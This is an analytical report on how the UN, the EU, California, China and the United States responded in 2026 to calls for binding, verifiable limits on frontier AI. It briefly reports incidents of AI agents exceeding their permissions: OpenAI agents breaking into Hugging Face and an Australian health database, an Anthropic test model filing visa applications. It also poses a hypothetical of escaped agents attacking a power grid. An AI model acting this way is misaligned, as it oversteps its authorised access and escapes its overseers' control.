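The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of all member states that companies, researchers and civil society groups also attend. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, led by the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, and the Panel's co-chairs presented their report. Guterres named four priorities there: safety, human rights, help for developing countries, and openness about the energy and water that AI uses. On safety, he asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to the United Nations text. He argued that incompatible national rules raise costs and protect no one.

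The Dialogue cannot adopt rules, set thresholds or give orders, and its co-chairs produce only a summary of the discussion. It deals with civilian AI, so it could not have negotiated the ban on killer robots that Guterres demanded in his opening speech. It next meets in New York in May 2027, according to UNOG Newsroom's *AI Governance*. The co-chairs of that session are supposed to consult governments on common priorities, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. A two-day annual meeting could not settle which tests a frontier model must pass, so states would have to negotiate that separately.

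For most countries, though, the Dialogue is the only international forum on AI governance they take part in. Guterres's advisory group found in 2024 that 118 countries took part in none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, while seven countries took part in all of them. Ten days after the Geneva meeting, Guterres told a conference in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or companies" (Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026)). He also asked governments to support a Global Fund for AI and a training network, for which more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres.

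In September Guterres asked a few countries to start without the rest. The two positions are compatible if the frontier powers deal with the urgent dangers and everyone else then joins in writing the rules. But the first participants in a negotiation have often settled the important points before other countries join.

### The farewell address and the Security Council meeting

In his last address to the Assembly, on 22 September, Guterres set out his request of the previous week as a clearer list. He said the countries leading in AI "must share information on emerging safety risks", cooperate on testing and evaluation, and work toward common safeguards. He now described the "multilateral mechanism" he had mentioned to AP as a "multilateral AI risk management framework". Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 speeches, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the UN count in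 the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), a UN News story, puts the number at 135, up from three in 2017.

The Security Council took up AI the next day. Britain had convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea convened another in September 2025. At the end of 2025, four of the Council's 15 members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) signed a joint statement that did not commit anyone else, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

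The meeting of 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the dangers of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. France, which held the presidency, argued that AI gives more people access to cyber, biological and chemical expertise that can be used for harmful as well as peaceful purposes. That would make AI a matter for a body responsible for international peace. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

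Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the members. All four wanted countries to handle reports of AI incidents in a common way, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio asked for an agreed definition of an incident, and Amodei asked for a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. Altman wanted secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could warn one another. Delangue suggested requiring companies to share the full record of what an agent did.

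They agreed less on other points. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI. Delangue feared the concentration of powerful AI in a few companies and countries more than powerful AI itself. He wanted more open-source tools and less talk that frightens people.

The permanent members disagreed more. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write common rules within the UN. Russia's deputy ambassador replied that each state should decide on its own controls, and that international talks should be between governments and by consensus (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). China's ambassador called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or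 "to constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to seek a single set of global standards when his country leads the G20 in 2027, though the G20, which has no veto, cannot make binding decisions.

### The summit in Barbados

On 16 September, Guterres said there was no time to prepare a summit for the following week. The UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. More than 250 people came from governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026). They represented all the groups Guterres had wanted to involve.

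Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework within a year and to back it with independent, credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The UN's own story, published by allAfrica as *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), opens with a more modest call to begin discussions. Guterres also wanted countries to report near misses as well as serious incidents, use the same terms and run comparable tests, but he accepted that no single way of managing AI risk would suit every country.

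The summit's Call to Action asked governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of processors to give every country a basic level of computing power. They urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. This is probably the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, which Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* mentions.

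Guterres had called for a different summit in his September warning. A country that can test AI systems is better able to protect its people, and Barbadian prime minister Mia Mottley was right that a government cannot regulate what it does not understand. But a shared pool of processors in the Caribbean does not restrain developers in California or Beijing.

### The speech of 24 November

At the Security Council the next day, Guterres repeated his Geneva requests for common baselines and evaluation methods, and called for safeguards that match the risks. He told governments to use the Panel to give every country the same evidence and the Dialogue to give every country a voice. He said that AI-driven falsehoods make wars harder to end, because "parties that cannot agree on what is real cannot agree on peace". He also said that the companies must be held accountable.

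Guterres later said, in Xinhua's paraphrase, that AI had set off an uncontrolled race driven by commercial interests and geopolitical rivalry. In September, he had not said that a race was under way. The later remark may have referred to a race for resources and capability, since he went straight on to discuss energy, water and minerals. The published account contains no new evidence that safety standards had fallen.

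### An empty chair in January

Guterres leaves office on 31 December, nearly eleven months before the deadline he proposed. The Security Council has to recommend his successor to the General Assembly, and any permanent member can block a candidate. By 4 December the Council had held ten secret straw polls without a result, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

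Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade body, had support from 11 of the Council's 15 members, but two permanent members opposed her. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight supporters and one permanent member against her. Rafael Grossi, who runs the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), had seven supporters and three permanent members against him. Massoud (2026) noted in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?* that the Charter has no rule for a Council deadlock. Diplomats have speculated that an under-secretary-general might act as caretaker.

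Governments therefore have no incoming Secretary-General whose view of AI they could take into account. A caretaker would find it hard to press the United States and China for a framework that neither has agreed to negotiate.

### Climate, nuclear and aviation models

Guterres has not said what kind of body would provide independent oversight. Three existing organisations show what is possible:

| Organisation | What it does | Why governments take notice |
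|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Assesses published research | They approve its summaries line by line |
| IAEA | Inspects nuclear sites and accounts for nuclear material | Treaties oblige most of them to admit inspectors |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Sets standards for aircraft, crews and airports | Other countries can restrict their airlines |

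The Scientific Panel already resembles the IPCC but works much faster. A full climate assessment takes six or seven years, partly because delegates argue over each line of the summaries. Oil producers can use this process to weaken the wording, but no government can easily disown the result. The AI Panel skips this step, which let it produce a report within months but also makes the report easy for the United States to ignore.

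The Panel also depends on what developers choose to disclose, whereas climate scientists can measure sea temperatures without oil companies' cooperation. To match the IPCC, the Panel would need governments to require developers to hand over test results and incident reports.

Inspectors need something to count. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts plutonium and enriched uranium, and treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Chips are the closest equivalent in AI, but the number needed for a dangerous model keeps falling.

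An AI treaty modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would exempt the United States and China, where most frontier developers work, from mandatory inspections. The nuclear treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. The five countries that had tested one by 1967, which are also the permanent members of the Security Council, admit inspectors only to sites they volunteer. The treaty also promised help with civilian nuclear energy to countries that renounced nuclear weapons. An AI treaty could offer shared computing power in the same way, but this would be little incentive for countries that already have plenty.

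Inspectors can only report a violation, and others must then act on it. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003. The Council imposed broad sanctions only after the country exploded a nuclear device in October 2006.

The governing council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopts standards by a two-thirds vote, but ICAO cannot ground an airline. A country that departs from a standard must notify the others, which can then restrict its airlines. In May 2021 the American aviation regulator found that Mexico did not meet ICAO standards, and it stopped Mexican airlines from adding flights to the United States until September 2023. This model suits AI better than the nuclear one in one respect, because American and Chinese developers want foreign customers just as airlines want access to foreign airports.

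Officials can refuse to let an airliner land, but an AI model reaches its users through the internet, and nobody can recall its weights once they are published. Aviation standards also draw on decades of crash investigations whose findings countries share, and AI has no comparable record.

Incident reporting is the most promising place to begin. All four of the Security Council's outside speakers asked for it, as did Guterres in Bridgetown. It requires no inspectors and no agreement on how fast AI should develop, and a developer can learn from a rival's escaped agent without giving up its lead. Its weakness is that a failure inside a laboratory is easy to hide, unlike a plane crash. A reporting system would therefore need either whistleblower protection or outside evaluators on the premises.

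### China's proposed organisation

China has proposed a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang announced it in Shanghai in July 2025, and China suggested basing it there. Chinese officials said it would help developing countries benefit from AI and would coordinate countries' strategies and technical standards. That would make it closer to a development agency than an inspection body. China presents the plan as a complement to the UN, and The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that Beijing does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework.

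The proposal could attract countries that want models and training more than they want rules. Its defect for Guterres's purpose is that Washington is unlikely to join an AI organisation based in Shanghai, and a body with only one of the two main competitors cannot stop a race between them. The American alternative has the same defect. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a Washington summit and promoted partnerships among free-market economies, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

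### Why the United States refuses

American officials have consistently opposed global governance of AI. In September 2025, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Klare 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). In June, Helberg argued that governments should focus on AI's opportunities rather than on restricting it. A year after his first speech, Kratsios warned that even international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

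The fear of authoritarian influence has some basis. Russia initiated the UN convention on cybercrime, which the Assembly adopted in December 2024, and human rights groups objected that its surveillance powers could help governments pursue their critics. The worry about drift has some basis too. In July Guterres asked for common baselines, and by November he was asking for a framework with independent oversight and a deadline.

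Still, the UN cannot impose such a framework on the United States, which can veto any Security Council resolution and refuse to ratify any treaty. If the United States took part, it would mainly lose the ability to say that no international standard exists. It would also benefit, because American companies would rather meet one set of testing rules than dozens, as Guterres's remark about patchworks implies.

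The case for giving other countries a voice is strongest where they bear the risk. Australia does not host OpenAI and had no say in how the company tested the agent that entered an Australian health database. Altman also told the Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Governments that help write a rule are also more likely to pass the laws needed to enforce it. None of this requires the UN to control AI centrally, and the Trump administration could accept shared evidence and incident reports while rejecting everything else.

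### Slowness, the veto and the companies

The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* notes that many UN procedures date from the era of telegrams. Governments promised a scientific panel in September 2024 and received its first report 21 months later, in July 2026, a long wait given how quickly agents' abilities grow.

However, most of the delay came before the Panel existed. Once its members started, they wrote the report in about six weeks and issued a brief on agents less than three months later. The Security Council can also move fast when its members agree. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it obliged every country to criminalise the financing of terrorism. Disagreement slows the UN more than its procedures do, and faster procedures would not have changed Kratsios's answer.

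The veto is a harder problem, because the Council is the only UN body that could bind the frontier powers, and two of them can block it. Other states can work around a veto only with measures that don't bind those powers. They can fund the Panel, use its tests in their own laws and put AI on the Council's agenda, which takes nine votes and allows no veto. If enough states with large markets used the tests in their laws, developers might follow them to sell there, whatever their own governments thought.

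Companies hold most of the knowledge and computing power but have no vote at the UN. Airlines have no vote at ICAO either, but they follow its standards because national regulators make them. The UN can also admit companies without giving them a vote. The International Telecommunication Union, which helps run the Dialogue's secretariat, has hundreds of corporate members. Limiting talks to governments, as Russia insists, would exclude the people who can explain what happened inside a laboratory. Companies that help write the standards for their own products also need watching, which a small state with no AI experts would struggle to do. The capacity-building that dominated Bridgetown therefore has some bearing on frontier safety.

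## Whether national rules and US–China talks meet his conditions

The UN cannot bind the United States or China without their consent, so any binding limit on frontier AI has to come from governments, acting alone or by agreement. Guterres called national action "essential" and global coordination "indispensable". His remarks of 16 September, as Xinhua reported them, are detailed enough to serve as a standard for judging what governments had done by December 2026.

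### Four tests

- Does the measure bind? Guterres said that slowing AI would take "more than good intentions". A measure passes if breaking it leads to a legal penalty or violates a treaty.
- Can outsiders check it? He objected to pauses that nobody could verify. A measure passes if someone other than the company or country concerned can find out whether it is complying.
- Does it apply evenly to competitors? He objected to pauses that were isolated or uneven. A measure passes if the main rivals, American and Chinese, face the same terms.
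- Does it cover the most powerful systems? He asked when increasingly powerful systems would need stronger safeguards. A measure passes if it covers frontier models, including those that a company uses only internally.

Guterres was criticising voluntary pauses and did not set these tests. Laws and diplomatic talks also have other purposes, and a measure can be useful even if it fails a test. For example, a hotline between two governments can prevent a war without binding either of them.

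### The EU's duties for the largest models

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of the largest models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, examine models, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

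The July 2026 amendment delayed part of the EU's AI Act. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, now start in December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as lifts start in August 2028. The amendment did not delay the duties for the largest models, which are the rules closest to Guterres's concern.

Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which commits signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. Meta refused to sign the code, so it must show in another way that it meets the same legal duties.

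The act applies to every developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, so American and Chinese rivals face the same rules. In practice, the Commission has more power over a company with European offices and customers than over a Chinese laboratory that publishes its model's weights online. The laboratory must appoint a representative in the EU if its model poses systemic risk, but a fine is hard to collect from a company with no European assets. Developers can also withhold models from the EU, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation. Europeans were still exposed to the effects of those models' use elsewhere.

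### California's law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. This makes companies' voluntary safety policies enforceable, because the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its framework or makes materially false statements about it.

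However, the company still writes its own promise and can change it, as long as it publishes any significant change, with its reasons, within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic was therefore able to drop its commitment to pause without breaking the law. California's penalties are also small. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue would owe the state at most $1 million for one violation, or 0.005 per cent of its revenue, while it could owe the EU up to $600 million.

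Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls also counts, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the worst publicly known failure of control that year. They hurt nobody and were under evaluation at the time, so lawyers could argue about whether the law would have required a report.

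The law does better on internal use, because large developers must regularly summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from models they have not released. It doesn't require an outside audit, so the state relies mostly on what companies write and on employees, whom the law protects if they report serious dangers. The law could also face a federal lawsuit, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

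### China's rules at home and at the border

Since August 2023, Chinese law has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to keep its output within legal limits. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. Under official technical guidance from 2024, developers should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable.

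These rules are binding, and Chinese regulators can stop a service from launching, a power that no American regulator has over a chatbot. But the guidance is mostly about content. Its list of 31 risks starts with violations of "core socialist values" and also includes discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and infringements of other people's rights. A model could pass even if it were very good at breaking into computers. The 2023 rules also exempt companies and institutes that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so they don't cover a powerful model used only inside a laboratory. A safety framework that a Chinese standards committee published in September 2025 does discuss loss of control, but it is voluntary.

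Foreign governments cannot check any of this for themselves. An American official who wants to know how a Chinese laboratory tests its strongest model must rely on what the laboratory publishes or on intelligence.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology that developers have already made public. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

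China's commerce ministry said one aim of the draft was to prevent misuse, and a licence could keep a dangerous model from a careless buyer. But the draft only governs who receives the technology. It doesn't require developers to build it carefully, so a Chinese company could comply fully without doing any testing. The American limits on selling chips to China have the same gap, since they affect how fast a rival can develop AI but not its safety standards.

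### The White House Accord

The leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, because Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use the new term. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes the two-page text. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

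1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it hacks into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The Accord creates no legal duties for now, though the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data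 centre expansion* (2026).

The Accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The deadline for the board committee is less firm. Companies "will aim" to convene it by 31 January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026) points out.

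The four layers closely resemble the way large American companies check their accounts, a system supervised by an agency Clayton used to chair. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. It approved accounts that hid enormous debts, and Enron collapsed the following year. Congress then created a public body to inspect auditors and banned them from selling many other services to companies they audit. Nobody inspects the auditors under the Accord. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and the public may never see the findings. If a company advertises an audit and then skips it, customers or regulators might accuse it of deception, but this protection is much weaker than a rule requiring the audit.

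The White House also calls the standards "internal", so the six companies could each adopt different ones. But the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which may make their standards more alike. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company.

The Accord's coverage is stronger than that of most of the laws, though, because it begins during training and specifically includes the danger of models entering other people's systems. Zuckerberg and Huang also signed it, two weeks after rejecting a coordinated slowdown. They may have signed because the Accord doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

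Like Guterres, the task force has asked for prompt reports of failures. In October its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", according to The Next Web's *Trump's AI task force starts work* (2026). The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, a defence under-secretary, is to build a system for companies to warn the government of hacks and similar problems. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October. That meeting began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The period ends on 12 February 2027, after all the companies' deadlines.

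### Trump and China in high-level week

Xi did not attend the General Assembly, but he was in Washington on a state visit from 23 to 25 September, while the Assembly was in session. The leaders of the two countries that Guterres most wanted to bring together therefore met that week.

Trump showed little interest in new rules. Jordan Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reports that Trump said he would "leave it exactly where it is", referring to the regulation of advanced AI, and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail. Prosecutors can punish a person who uses AI to commit a crime, though usually only after the harm is done. They would find it harder to act when an AI agent breaks into a computer without being told to, because the main US law against hacking requires someone to have gained access intentionally.

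Trump has supported at least one international measure. In his speech to the Assembly in September 2025, he offered to lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using an AI system to verify compliance. He seems to object specifically to outside limits on American AI companies.

Xi said publicly in Washington that AI must remain "under human control". China's ambassador had been just as general at the Security Council, and neither man proposed a specific limit in the remarks the press quoted. China's language is closer to Guterres's than Trump's is, but while the United States refuses to negotiate, China can praise cooperation without having to open its laboratories to outsiders.

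### The September dialogue and incident channel

The two governments put some of their September results in writing. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits", with the next round in November. The White House also announced both. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that it said Xi had agreed to use the new term. Xinhua's English announcement used "artificial intelligence".

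American officials described the results more modestly. Mills quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying that the summit brought "no specific new AI developments". American and Chinese officials had already held talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, which produced no joint statement.

The incident channel is the more useful result. Suppose a few hundred agents escaped from an American laboratory and broke into the control system of a Chinese power grid, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Chinese officials would see an attack from American computers and might have hours to decide whether Washington had ordered it. A quick and believable explanation could prevent retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 for similar reasons, and in 1971 agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear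 weapon.

Xinhua's announcement does not say what counts as an incident, who must report one, or how soon. A government can report only what it knows, so the US–China channel also depends on companies telling their own governments first. A government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident. If companies shared the full record of an agent's actions, as the head of Hugging Face wanted, a true explanation would be easier to believe.

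A channel also fails if one side refuses to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. In September 2026 the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Analysts told CBS that such working groups could help keep disputes from escalating, though the summit had produced no major breakthrough.

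### The talks in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time that year. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. In its account of the meeting, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

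That same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the two men's positions as opposed. Trump can reject global regulation and still support a deal with China, since a deal between two governments is not global regulation. But without a written text, nobody can tell whether a "guardrail" means a test, a ban or a promise of further talks.

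The claim about weapons comes from US treasury secretary Scott Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

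In Lima in November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. Bessent's version of the commitment covers far more decisions but has much less official backing.

It may also require very little, since an officer who approves a target after 20 seconds is "involved" in the decision. American policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves commanders to decide what is appropriate. While the leaders were in Shenzhen, American diplomats in Geneva were still resisting an immediate ban on autonomous weapons. Geneva would have been the obvious place to announce a strict rule about human control if Washington had accepted one.

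### How the measures compare

| Measure | Does it bind? | Can outsiders check it? | Does it apply evenly to rivals? | Does it cover the most powerful systems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, with large fines | Partly: the Commission can examine models | Mostly, among those who offer models in the EU | Mostly, but its reach over internal use is unclear |
| California's law | Yes, with small fines | Partly: reports and whistleblowers, no required audit | Partly: hard to enforce in China | Yes, including internal use |
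| China's domestic rules | Yes | Only by Chinese authorities | No: public services in China only | Partly: public services, tested mainly for content |
| China's draft export controls | Not yet, apart from registration | Only by Chinese authorities | No: exports from China only | Partly: transfers abroad, not development |
| White House Accord | No | Partly: auditors whom the companies hire | No: six American companies | Yes, from training onwards |
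| US–China dialogue and incident channel | No | No | Yes | Undefined |
| Shenzhen statements | No | No | Yes, as officials described them | Undefined, apart from military decisions |

No measure meets all four conditions. The EU's law comes closest, but the governments that wrote it host few frontier developers. The United States and China have each made binding rules for themselves, but the arrangements that include both countries are not binding.

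The measures could still support one another. If auditors under the Accord used the tests that European law requires, an American company could show both governments the same results. If the task force's reporting system worked, Washington would have reports to send through the incident channel. China would then need a comparable system, and its published rules on generative AI are a poor basis for one because they focus on what chatbots say.

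### Would American rules hand the lead to China?

In May 2026 Trump cancelled a signing ceremony for an order on frontier AI because he disliked the draft. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else, and that he would not risk losing that lead (Fortune, 2026). He later signed a version without a ceremony. The risk of losing the lead is the main American argument against binding rules, and its strength depends on what a rule slows down.

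Suppose American developers are eight months ahead, and a testing rule delays the release of each new model by one month. Their lead in released products falls to seven months and stays there, because the delay is the same for every model. A rule that slows development itself keeps shrinking the lead. If American developers move at 90 per cent of their former speed while their rivals keep theirs, the eight-month lead disappears in 80 months, or in 16 months if they move at half speed.

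Duties to test, audit and report are like the one-month wait, and none of the measures in the table limits the speed of AI development. The argument is weak against them, but much stronger against the unilateral slowdown that some researchers want. Even a month could matter if AI systems were improving their successors very quickly, but a developer in that position would also have the most to fear from an untested model. China's example also weakens the argument, because its companies have needed official clearance for public chatbots since 2023 and still make the best openly released models.

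The usual reply is that both countries want to avoid accidents, so they can cooperate on safety while competing on everything else. That argument holds for failures that cross borders. An AI agent that escapes in California can damage a hospital in Shanghai, so China benefits if American companies contain their agents, whichever country is ahead. In 1972, during the Cold War, the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to prevent collisions and dangerous manoeuvres at sea because neither wanted to start a war by mistake.

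But a shared interest in avoiding accidents doesn't settle how much speed governments should give up for it. The navies had that interest and still kept all their ships. A country that believes the winner of the AI race will dominate the loser may accept a high risk of accidents, just as the developers in the worked example cut testing when they expected to bear too little of the harm. The reply therefore supports incident reports, shared findings about escaped agents and perhaps common tests. To justify a joint limit on speed, its supporters would also have to persuade both governments that a country could survive coming second.

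### What followed his appeal and what came from it

The United States and China announced their dialogue and incident channel ten days after Guterres asked the leading AI countries to talk, and in November Trump spoke of guardrails, as Guterres had. But there is no good evidence that Guterres caused any of this. Governments prepare state visits over months, and American and Chinese officials had been discussing AI risk since at least 2024. Xinhua's announcement attributes the agreement to Xi's visit and does not mention the UN.

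The Accord has more obvious origins than Guterres's warning. Infosecurity Magazine links the Accord's language about hacking to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside systems. Amodei had also proposed outside evaluators four days before Guterres spoke. The European and Californian laws were in force well before September. China's draft export controls fit its rivalry with the United States better than they fit anything Guterres asked for.

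The UN's own follow-up, including the Bridgetown summit and the proposal for a multilateral framework, can be traced to Guterres. He may also have made it slightly easier for Trump and Xi to present their talks as responsible, but nobody can measure that. Emirates 24|7 reported on 24 November, five days after the leaders met in Shenzhen, that he was still asking for a global safety framework, so he evidently did not think they had supplied one.
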